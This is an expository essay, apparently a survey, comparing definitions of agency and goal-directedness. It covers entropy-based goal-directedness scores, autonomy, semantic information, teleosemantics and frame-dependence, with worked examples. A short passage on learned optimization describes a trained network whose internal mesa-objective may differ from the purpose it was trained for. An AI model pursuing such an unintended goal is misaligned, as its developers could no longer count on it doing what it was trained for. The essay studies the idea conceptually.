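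Kenton and colleagues accept this and describe a choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system, a point that Abel and colleagues make about agency in general. All three thermometer models contain an agent, but another choice of variables might leave none. For example, a man whose only option in the model is to turn on a sprinkler has no agency in that model once the sprinkler breaks, though he may still be free to walk around the garden. Within a given frame, experiments determine whether there is an agent, and two observers who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and change them, should get the same result.

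### Measuring how well a goal predicts choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues avoid the division into mechanisms and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, is the comparison with random guessing described earlier.

The observer first needs to know what behaviour to expect from a system with that goal. For every average reward that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that systems that make mistakes are not excluded. Entropy measures this randomness, hence the name. The method is meant to assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. In a Markov decision process, these policies are Boltzmann-rational, with different values of β, and the value of each action takes into account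 that the system may also make mistakes later.

For a reward function U and a system with policy π, the score is

MEG(π, U) = highest value, over policies π′ in this set, of E[ sum over decisions of ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

d is the choice the system makes, s is what it knows when it chooses, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm is higher when π′ gave the actual choice a higher probability, and subtracting ln(1/n) removes the score a random guess would get.

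Take a mouse that sees the cheese on one side and goes to it 80% of the time, and suppose that the reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational mouse would go to the cheese 88% of the time and average 0.76, which is too good, so the observer lowers β. At β = ln 2, or about 0.69, the model mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm is then

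0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

and a random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is the 0.19 given earlier. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and its logarithm is 0, which gives the maximum of 0.69.

These numbers measure evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese on 16 trials out of 20, the total is 20 × 0.19, or about 3.9, so the sequence is about 47 times as probable under the best-fitting goal-directed policy as under coin-tossing. Because the observer picks β after seeing the choices, an estimate from a few trials tends to be slightly too high. Even a mouse choosing at random would seldom split 20 trials exactly ten and ten, and any other split gives a score above zero.

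Fitting β also makes the units of reward irrelevant. If an observer always used β = 1, a mouse that never missed the cheese would seem more goal-directed when the reward was 2 than when it was 1, because the predicted probability of its choice would rise from 0.88 to 0.98. With β free to vary, doubling the reward just halves the best β.

### When the goal is unknown

Often the observer does not know which reward function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of reward functions, such as all those that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. There are effectively three of these, in which getting the cheese is better than missing it, worse, or no different. For larger problems, they represent the reward function with a neural network and adjust the network and β until the predictions stop improving.

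They tested this in the windy grid beside a cliff. The system gets 10 for being in the goal square, −10 for being in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes it one extra square towards the cliff. In one experiment they increased the error rate ε of epsilon-greedy policies and scored each policy for both the actual reward function and the best one the network could find.

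| Error rate ε | Score for the actual reward function | Score for the best reward function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the actual reward function is already very low at an error rate of 0.1, compared with 37.8 for an optimal policy with a single goal square. This is probably because a Boltzmann-rational system rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while these policies were as likely to blunder at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The network could search for a reward function that penalised such blunders only slightly. If so, a low score for the correct goal may only mean that the observer is wrong about how the system makes mistakes.

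In the experiment with larger goal regions, widening the region from one square to four halved the score for the actual reward function, but the score for the highest-scoring one found stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a reward function covering only those squares predicted it better than the one the policy actually optimised. A high score therefore does not mean that the observer has found the right goal.

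The network can also miss the best reward function, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that its result is only a lower bound. With one goal square, the search averaged 34.3, although a search over all reward functions should reach at least 37.8, the figure for the actual one.

They list several other limitations. The observer has to be able to run different policies in the environment, and recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be impractical for large problems. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

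The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would mean little, because a system's own actions are a trivial goal. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals and does not establish that the system has none.

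The measure also has trouble telling means from ends. On the icy floor, the mouse's choice affects its chance of getting the cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as the score for the final outcome. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 both for wanting the cheese and for wanting to be in the right-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues consider this useful because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without following its effects far into the future. Kenton and colleagues, however, can tell the two goals apart by moving the cheese and seeing how the mouse responds.

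### Avoided cheese, absent cheese and a black hole

For a mouse that always flees the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system earns less reward than random choice would. This correction works when the reward function is known. It makes no difference when the observer is searching over reward functions, because the search will find the one that rewards missing the cheese, and the mouse will score 0.69 for pursuing that goal. This seems right for a mouse that is afraid of cheese. The observer can tell from the score that the mouse's behaviour is organised around the cheese, but has to look at the reward function to tell whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

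Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is too permissive as it stands, because any system would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. If there is no cheese in the maze, for example, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other policy.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system's score is always zero for an outcome it cannot affect. All policies then earn the same average reward, so the most random policy that earns it chooses every action with equal probability, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so strictly speaking every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it is hardly an objection to a measure of evidence, since an untossed coin likewise gives no evidence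 about whether it is biased.

Their stronger point is that the score mixes up having a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse that desperately searches an empty maze scores zero, the same as a mouse that is asleep. Watching the mouse in other mazes helps only partly. If the cheese is missing on half the trials and the mouse goes straight to it on the others, the average score is 0.35, half of the maximum, because searching on the empty trials adds nothing, however hard the mouse searches. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that might separate the two. The observer first measures what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

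They also replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the zero-score result covers this case depends on how it is formalised, because the mouse does make choices and those choices lead to different states. The formula still gives zero if the only outcome that counts is ending up in the black hole, since every policy achieves that equally well. But if the observer also records the side from which the mouse fell in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for wanting to fall in from the left.

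## Definitions that place agency in the system itself

Under an intrinsic definition, facts about a bacterium itself determine whether it is an agent, regardless of whether anyone observes it. Different definitions base agency on how a system maintains itself, the information it needs to survive, the history that shaped it, or the procedure by which it chooses its actions.

### Keeping itself going

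A bacterium such as *E. coli* can swim up a sugar gradient by sensing only how the concentration changes as it moves, not where the sugar is. It responds by adjusting how often its flagella switch their direction of rotation, which on average takes it towards more sugar. The sugar feeds the chemical reactions that maintain the bacterium, including its membrane and flagella.

Barandiaran and colleagues use this as their model case of an agent. They were dissatisfied with earlier definitions, which described agents as things that perceive, act or pursue goals without explaining those words. They also wanted to avoid a regress. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer draws a boundary around it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs a second observer, and so on. This argument has less force against Orseau and colleagues, whose observer is a calculation and doesn't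 have to be an agent.

Their definition has two main parts. A system S is an agent, with respect to a particular way of interacting with its environment, if and only if:

1. S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. S also needs certain conditions that depend on the environment.
2. S modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes the constraints on it, in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

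The environment consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects. The first part of the definition is meant to give S a boundary of its own. It also gives S norms, because some events help the network continue and others threaten it. The bacterium's metabolism satisfies the first part, and its swimming satisfies the second.

Under a definition that places agency in the system itself, a gas in a container is not an agent, because the container sets its limits. A thermostat is not an agent either, because its parts do not keep one another in existence. A kitten that its mother pulls close in winter is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother regulates the interaction, so the kitten is not acting as an agent. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person but serve none of the person's norms, so they do not count as agency.

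Barandiaran and colleagues chose the word "modulates" with care. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also considered looking for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. Apart from a split second at the start, however, somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it move in much the same way. Their solution is to write the interaction as

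dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E)

where S and E are now the states of the system and the environment, and F and G depend on a set of background conditions. These two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The difference is that an agent can sometimes change one of the background conditions, p, by an amount that depends on its own state:

Δp = H(S)

The diver's muscles change p by taking the diver from solid ground into free fall, and gravity does the rest.

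Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides whether something is a background condition or just another variable. If a modeller treats the rotation of the flagella as another variable, the equations may become symmetrical again. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints cannot be rewritten in this way, but they still consider a more principled criterion highly desirable. Ideally, they want a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables. Abel and colleagues argue that all the conditions depend on a prior choice of frame.

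The definition is harder to apply to a reflex that helps an animal but runs independently of the rest of its body. Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent to act as a whole, and they say that a subsystem following a fixed norm of its own works like an external constraint. They list the status of reflexes as an open question. The same question arises for bacteria. Their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. A bacterium whose sensors controlled its flagella regardless of its metabolism might follow the same path up the gradient and still not qualify as an agent.

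The 2009 definition does not require life. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, provided that they sustain one another. But it excludes systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function its programmers fixed. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

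### Information that a system needs to survive

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition classifies systems as agents or non-agents without quantifying anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define a quantity that anyone could in principle calculate for a rock, a hurricane or a bacterium. They wanted to separate information that means something to a system from mere correlation. Economists often do this by assuming a goal, so that tomorrow's share prices are meaningful to a trader who wants money. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal rather than for the system. They count information as meaningful if the system needs it to go on existing.

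They measure how well a system persists by its **viability**, which they define as the negative of its entropy after a period of time τ:

V = sum over states x of p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Entropy is low when a system is almost certain to be in one of a few states, and high when the probability is spread over many. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is very unlikely to be alive.

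The test is to scramble the correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else as it was, and see how much viability falls. Suppose that a mouse knows which of two boxes contains cheese and will die if it opens the wrong one. A living mouse is in one of 4 equally likely states and a dead one is in one of 1,024, since there are many more ways to decay than to live. A mouse that knows the right box always survives, so its entropy is 2 bits and its viability is −2. After scrambling, the mouse is just as confident as before, but it is right only half the time. The entropy is now

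1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 7 bits

where the first 1 is the uncertainty about whether the mouse is alive. Viability has fallen from −2 to −7, so one bit of information about the cheese is worth 5 bits of viability.

Some of the information a system has may be useless to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the meaningful part by scrambling as much information as they can without reducing the system's viability, then counting what is left. In their example, a simulated creature starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which of them has food. Identifying one of five equally likely locations takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the creature can eat any food within one step, so it does not matter whether the food is in the second, third or fourth location. Treating these three as one outcome gives probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of about 1.37 bits, so about 60% of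 the creature's information is meaningful.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the same idea informally to larger systems. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would still be a hurricane an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter are more likely to die if somebody moves them to an unfamiliar forest. For a bacterium that keeps sampling the water as it swims, the relevant test is to scramble the information it keeps receiving from its environment, not the information it had at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of meaningful information.

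One of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own examples, a hypothetical mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, is a problem for this suggestion. Scrambling the mutant's information would help it survive, so the *value* of that information is negative. The *amount* of meaningful information is never negative, because it includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. The mutant could therefore be as much of an agent as a normal bacterium when measured by amount, but much less of one when measured by value. They leave open which measure is best for identifying agents.

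They acknowledge that the researcher chooses the boundary of the system, the period τ and the initial probabilities. The bird's memory of its stores is worth little over an hour but a great deal over a winter. The initial probabilities matter even for rocks. Suppose soft rocks lie only in sheltered fields and hard rocks only in exposed ones. Swapping them at random would put some soft rocks where the weather destroys them, so by this test the rocks had meaningful information about their fields. With equal numbers of each kind, that information would amount to one bit, the same as the mouse had about the cheese.

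The researcher also decides what counts as persisting. A frozen mouse can have low entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish staying alive from turning into something else equally orderly. They argue in its defence that almost any goal requires the system to keep existing, and that viability, unlike most goals, can be defined for every physical system. They also suggest replacing the researcher's other choices with one rule, which selects the boundary, period and probabilities that give the most meaningful information. This might not help with the rocks, since the rule would favour the arrangement in which soft rocks lie in sheltered fields.

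### What a state was selected to do

Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore how a system came to exist, but for the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a system's origin gives its internal states their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the idea by analogy with organs. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because natural selection favoured hearts for it. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function. In the same way, an internal state can have the function of representing food even when it does so incorrectly.

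In Dretske's version, a state indicates a condition if, in the right circumstances, the state occurs only when the condition holds. The state *represents* the condition if evolution or learning recruited it to indicate that condition and to cause some movement. Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state. A frog flicks out its tongue when it sees something small, dark and moving. On her account, the frog's visual state represents food, because tongue-flicking helped ancestral frogs only when food was there.

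David Papineau's version of this approach applies most directly to goals, because it is about desires. On his account, a desire's goal is the effect that led selection to favour the ability to form that desire. For example, a desire counts as a desire for food because desires of that kind caused our ancestors to get food.

A theory of this kind can apply to machines if training counts as a suitable form of selection. Dretske also developed a theory of minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin uses this theory as the starting point for an account of machine learning.

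The best-known objection is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. By coincidence, particles in a swamp form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks out, goes home and talks philosophy, and even Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But no selection process shaped any part of Swampman, so on a historical account he has no beliefs, desires or goals, at least at first. If learning counts as selection, he presumably acquires some later.

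Swampman has the same policy as Davidson and the same brain, molecule for molecule, so no experiment on his behaviour or his neurons could reveal that he lacked goals. Many philosophers cannot accept the conclusion that he has none. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this problem was the main reason the author's colleagues had not adopted the theory.

Dretske responded with another coincidence, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car. It matches the original except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" does not respond to the amount of fuel. Dretske argued that people would have no grounds for calling the gauge broken, because nobody had designed it to do anything. His argument is more convincing for a fuel gauge than for Swampman. If Swampman walks to the tap and fills a glass, we can predict what he will do next by supposing that he wants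 water, just as well as we could for Davidson.

Other defenders, including Millikan, say that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid could look and taste like water without being H₂O, and chemists would be right to say that it was not water. Similarly, goals may turn out to be states with a certain kind of history, even if people would intuitively say that Swampman has goals. Critics such as Jerry Fodor answer that science should classify things by what they can do, which would put Swampman's states in the same class as Davidson's. But biologists do not always classify things that way. For example, they still count a dialysis patient's failed kidneys as kidneys.

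The historical account needs no observer to decide whether selection happened, but it is hard to say what selection favoured. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that die in water with too much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the oxygen-free mud. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. The history of selection doesn't settle which description is right, because the magnets it favoured indicated where the oxygen-free water was by indicating the direction of the magnetic field.

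A philosopher could therefore choose either description, and Fodor objects that a meaning that depends on this choice is not a natural fact about the bacterium. Millikan replies that the steering system benefited only when the magnet pointed towards less oxygen, so that is what the magnet represents. On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state instead represents what the system was selected to respond to, and a frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things, not to their nutritional value. Papineau accepts that there may be no definite answer about what a state represents in creatures without separate beliefs and desires.

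The disagreement also affects which goals a creature is said to have. Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimu, which have a mutation that makes seeing red pleasant. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise, and so escape predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favoured the mutation only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan and Pietroski interpret the same history and behaviour differently. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's internal state represents an absence of snorf, a consequence she accepts. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red, and points out that they would happily walk up to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

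### Searching for the best option

AI researchers have a practical reason to look inside the system. Training may favour a network because it does well at one thing, while the network works towards something else. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the first its purpose and the second its goal. They say every AI system has a purpose, but only some have goals.

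"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" defines an **optimiser** as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A planning program qualifies because it generates plans, predicts their results and picks the best. The learning algorithm that trains a neural network also qualifies, because it searches through possible settings of the network. The trained network may itself be an optimiser, in which case the objective it uses in its search is called the **mesa-objective**.

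A system has a mesa-objective only if it contains a search that uses that objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from the "behavioural objective", which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. They suggest that even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever the brick does.

Their main illustration is a bottle cap, taken from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises for an outcome if that outcome is achieved much better than it would be if the system were absent or acting randomly. Far more water stays in a bottle with its cap on, so by that standard the cap optimises for keeping the water in. Filan says the cap is just a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it.

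Filan admits that the bottle cap is not a decisive case, because a definition that favours the simpler description can exclude both it and the rock in the pipe. He therefore adds the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. His liver helps his bank balance, since without it he would die and stop earning money, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. One commenter replied that the cap and the liver are both products of an optimiser, so perhaps the definition should apply to whatever produced them. Filan answered that this would make his liver the product of an optimiser for his income, which is still wrong.

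He later gave the opposite kind of counterexample in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose Filan is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but he is still trying to win.

The same problem affects Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test. If a forest ranger fed any bird that could not find its winter stores, scrambling the birds' memories would not reduce their chances of survival. The memories would therefore stop counting as meaningful, even though the birds use them exactly as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could accept this, because they set out to define the information a system needs, and these birds no longer need their memories. The result is stranger if the aim is to determine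 which systems are agents.

An account based on internal search gives the expected answers about the cap, the liver and the Go player. AlphaGo's policy network is a harder case, because it plays well but is not an optimiser unless its layers carry out some search of their own. A program that looked up its moves in an enormous table of earlier search results would not be an optimiser either, even if it made the same moves as the program that did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues accept that two systems can behave identically when only one of them is an optimiser. They are less sure how much this difference matters, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

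The definition also includes systems that hardly anyone would call agents. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list goes through a set of possibilities and applies an explicit criterion. Hubinger and colleagues set out to define optimisers, so this is no objection to them, but anyone using their definition for agents would have to add to it.

An observer still has to decide what counts as "search" and "explicitly represented". In a hand-written program, the list of options and the scoring rule are visible in the code. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and somebody has to decide which patterns among them amount to considering an option. A commenter on Filan's post proposed that an optimiser needs some way to sense the world, at least two possible actions, and a link between the sensing and the actions that tends to improve an outcome. The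 commenter then noticed that a bubble rising through water might qualify, if one says that it had the "option" of moving in another direction.

Another commenter concluded that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who do not understand how a system works. One reply was that a person can understand an optimisation algorithm completely, down to the physical level, and still see that it is optimising. This seems right for algorithms that people wrote. For other algorithms, Filan hoped for a definition that somebody could check without running the system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had produced one.

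### From agency to a particular goal

The table below applies the definitions to the same systems.

| System | Organisation | Physics | History | Inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium following sugar | Agent | Agent to some degree | Has selected functions | Probably not an optimiser |
| Swampman | Agent | Agent to some degree | No goals at first | Optimiser if Davidson was |
| Bottle cap | Not an agent | Almost no meaningful information | Only its designers' purpose | Not an optimiser |
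| Go program that plans ahead | Not an agent | Little meaningful information | Depends on whether training counts as selection | Optimiser |

The Go program does badly on a physical measure of agency because knowing the position of the stones does not help the computer survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can identify which features of the surroundings help a system persist, but not whether a bacterium's goal is sugar, energy or staying alive. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition has much the same limitation, since its norms come from what the system needs to maintain itself. They allow that a person's habits and culture can sustain norms of their own, which might explain why somebody would go on hunger strike. An observer would still have to work out which of these norms a particular action served.

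The historical and inner-search accounts can both identify a particular goal, but they may identify different ones. Evolution presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to children. On Papineau's account, it is therefore hard to avoid saying that the desire is for children, even in people who do not want any. Hubinger and colleagues would say that evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, but that the goal is whatever criterion the brain uses to choose between options. When a couple use contraception successfully, they get what they wanted, but their desire does not achieve what evolution selected it for.

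## Whether dependence on a frame makes agency subjective

Even definitions that place agency in the system itself leave some choices to whoever applies them. A researcher using Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition must pick a boundary and a time period, and one using Hubinger and colleagues' definition must decide what counts as search. Abel and colleagues argue that no definition can avoid such choices. If they are right, whether something is an agent may seem to be a matter of opinion.

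### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer cannot check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system does not determine.

For the boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. The best policy for the program can depend on where the boundary goes. They accept that drawing a boundary may only specify which system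 one means, so they do not base their argument on this condition alone.

A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. To test whether something is the source of its own motion, an observer needs a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged that the result depends on the variables in the model.

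Goals are too easy to attribute. An observer can describe a rock as trying to convince everybody that it is a rock, or a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C as wanting 20 °C. A reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a rule for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Whether a system counts as adapting depends on which changes the observer counts. The frozen network that follows the cheese adapts if a change in its output is enough, but not if its rule has to change.

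Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on all four choices, which together make up the reference frame. But a verdict can require a frame and still be the same in every frame. Suppose a system has a goal only if the observer draws its boundary widely, and adapts only if the observer draws it narrowly. Whether the system meets each condition depends on the boundary, but it never meets both at once, so it is not an agent either way.

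Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They do not seem to have published a proof since, but other researchers have made parts of a frame explicit. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent relative to a causal model, a utility function and a notion of rationality. In their main version, a variable is an agent if its policy always maximizes expected utility, however the rest of the model changes. A constant utility function would make every variable an agent, so they call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy differs in at least two situations.

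*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) lists a different set of choices, including what counts as outside the system, how to group its states into objects, and how far ahead to look. The paper keeps these choices fixed when comparing systems.

### Relative but not a matter of opinion

If a train is travelling at 100 km/h, a passenger walking forwards at 5 km/h relative to the train is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Velocity depends on a frame, but nobody thinks it is a matter of opinion. It doesn't depend on anyone being there either, since an empty train still moves relative to the ground.

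Some judgements about goals work the same way. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) discusses a gas in two chambers joined by a small door. A "demon", from Maxwell's thought experiment, opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, as if the gas had the goal of contracting. The gas's entropy falls, which is Samengo's criterion for goal-directed behaviour. However, the demon has to remember where the molecules came from. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, the total entropy stays the same and the system no longer has a goal.

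Samengo concludes that observers create agents by drawing boundaries. But the two entropy calculations do not contradict each other, and anyone who draws the same boundary will get the same result. The observer also does not control how well the description predicts what happens. As Samengo points out, if the demon worked only on weekdays, the theory that the gas wants to shrink would make worse predictions.

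In a more realistic example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline prediction of no change.

| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
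|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting charges people for the effect of their vote on others. Although the researchers chose to look at countries, they had no control over how accurate the predictions would be. The failure in the last row is harder to interpret, because they also assumed a particular formula for each country's preferences and trained a neural network to fill in the details. Another formula might have worked better.

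The comparison with velocity is limited, because a simple rule converts velocities from one frame to another but no general rule does this for agency. An observer can sometimes at least work out the most that a choice could matter. If a sceptic gives the blue balloon in Orseau and colleagues' maze a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/4, the odds in favour of an agent become at most 25 times lower. On the slow path to the blue balloon, they fall from about 98,000 to 1 to no less than about 3,900 to 1. Changing the list of hypotheses can matter far more. When Orseau and colleagues allowed changes of goal, odds of a trillion to one in favour of a device became even higher odds in favour of an agent.

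Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", which seems too strong, because an observer who has to make a choice can still have good reasons for it. Virgo and colleagues note that the designer of a robot can take the robot's good set from its specification, while a biologist can base an organism's good set on a hypothesis about its evolution. Abel and colleagues themselves say that it might be better not to treat the falling wall as the source of its action, and they suggest that observers could select frames by how well the frames predict or explain.

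Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, describes a similar view of causation. People divide the world into causes and effects according to what they know and can manipulate, but the structure that constrains them does not depend on the frame.

### Verdicts that survive a change of frame

If observers may use any frame, any verdict on whether a system is an agent could change with the frame they choose. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that models its surroundings, which requires internal parts. They say that an atom could qualify if a physicist treats it as a collection of particles, but not if the physicist treats it as a single thing.

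Some apparent conflicts are only about words. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, calls a meteorite that hits the Moon an "external agent" because someone studying the Moon's surface can ignore why it arrived. The term doesn't imply that the meteorite wants anything. Rovelli uses a separate term, "independent agent", for systems such as people, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

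A reasonable frame should at least exclude goals that fit every possible behaviour. With that restriction, Jørgensen and colleagues proved that certain systems are not agents under a wide range of descriptions. If each part of a system follows a fixed rule, whatever changes elsewhere, then grouping the parts into a larger unit cannot produce a non-trivial agent. The proof relies on the assumptions that every change in the simplified description corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one, and that the simplified description does not merge inputs that the parts respond to differently.

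Without the second condition, the frozen network could pass for a non-trivial agent, because an observer whose description merged "cheese on the left" with "cheese on the right" would think the network's policy had changed.

### Real patterns

The theorem concerns only what is not an agent. For a positive account, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is real and not merely apparent. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Random errors then change some of the dots.

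Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. It can be shorter to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't match them. These exceptions take roughly 70 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and roughly 730 if one in four is wrong. If half are wrong, the exceptions take about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People with different eyes or interests may notice different patterns, but that does not change which patterns are there.

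He applies this to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, and so can play chess against itself. The whole grid is visible, and anyone could predict the next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised the arrangement was playing chess could probably work out the move in their head. An observer who didn't realise this would miss something true about the arrangement, even if they were right about every cell.

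Real patterns also help people win bets. Dennett points out that astrologers find elaborate patterns in events, and that people have got rich by selling these patterns but not by betting on them.

More than one pattern may pass this test. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. Both are usually right, both treat their mistakes as noise, and neither can improve their own predictions by studying the other's successes. Dennett thinks both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact that determines which beliefs Ella really has.

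Here he disagrees with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Converting a temperature or a velocity from one system to another doesn't change what anyone predicts will happen, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. Goals may therefore depend on a frame more deeply than velocity does. Even so, a third observer who predicted Ella's behaviour no better than chance would be mistaken.

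Dennett's criterion is easy to meet. Saying that a dropped stone seeks the ground is shorter than listing its position at every instant, although Newton's laws describe the fall much better. The criterion supports the view that a goal can be a real feature of behaviour, but it does not show that everything whose behaviour meets it is an agent.

### Searle's distinction and the regress objection

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, distinguishes intrinsic features, which exist independently of any observer, from observer-relative ones. A banknote's weight is intrinsic, for example, but its value depends on people treating it as money. Preston explains that Searle considered computation observer-relative, because physics alone does not make anything a symbol, but considered the content of mental states intrinsic. By this reasoning, a thermostat wants a warm room only because people describe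 it that way, whereas a thirsty person wants water whatever anyone else thinks.

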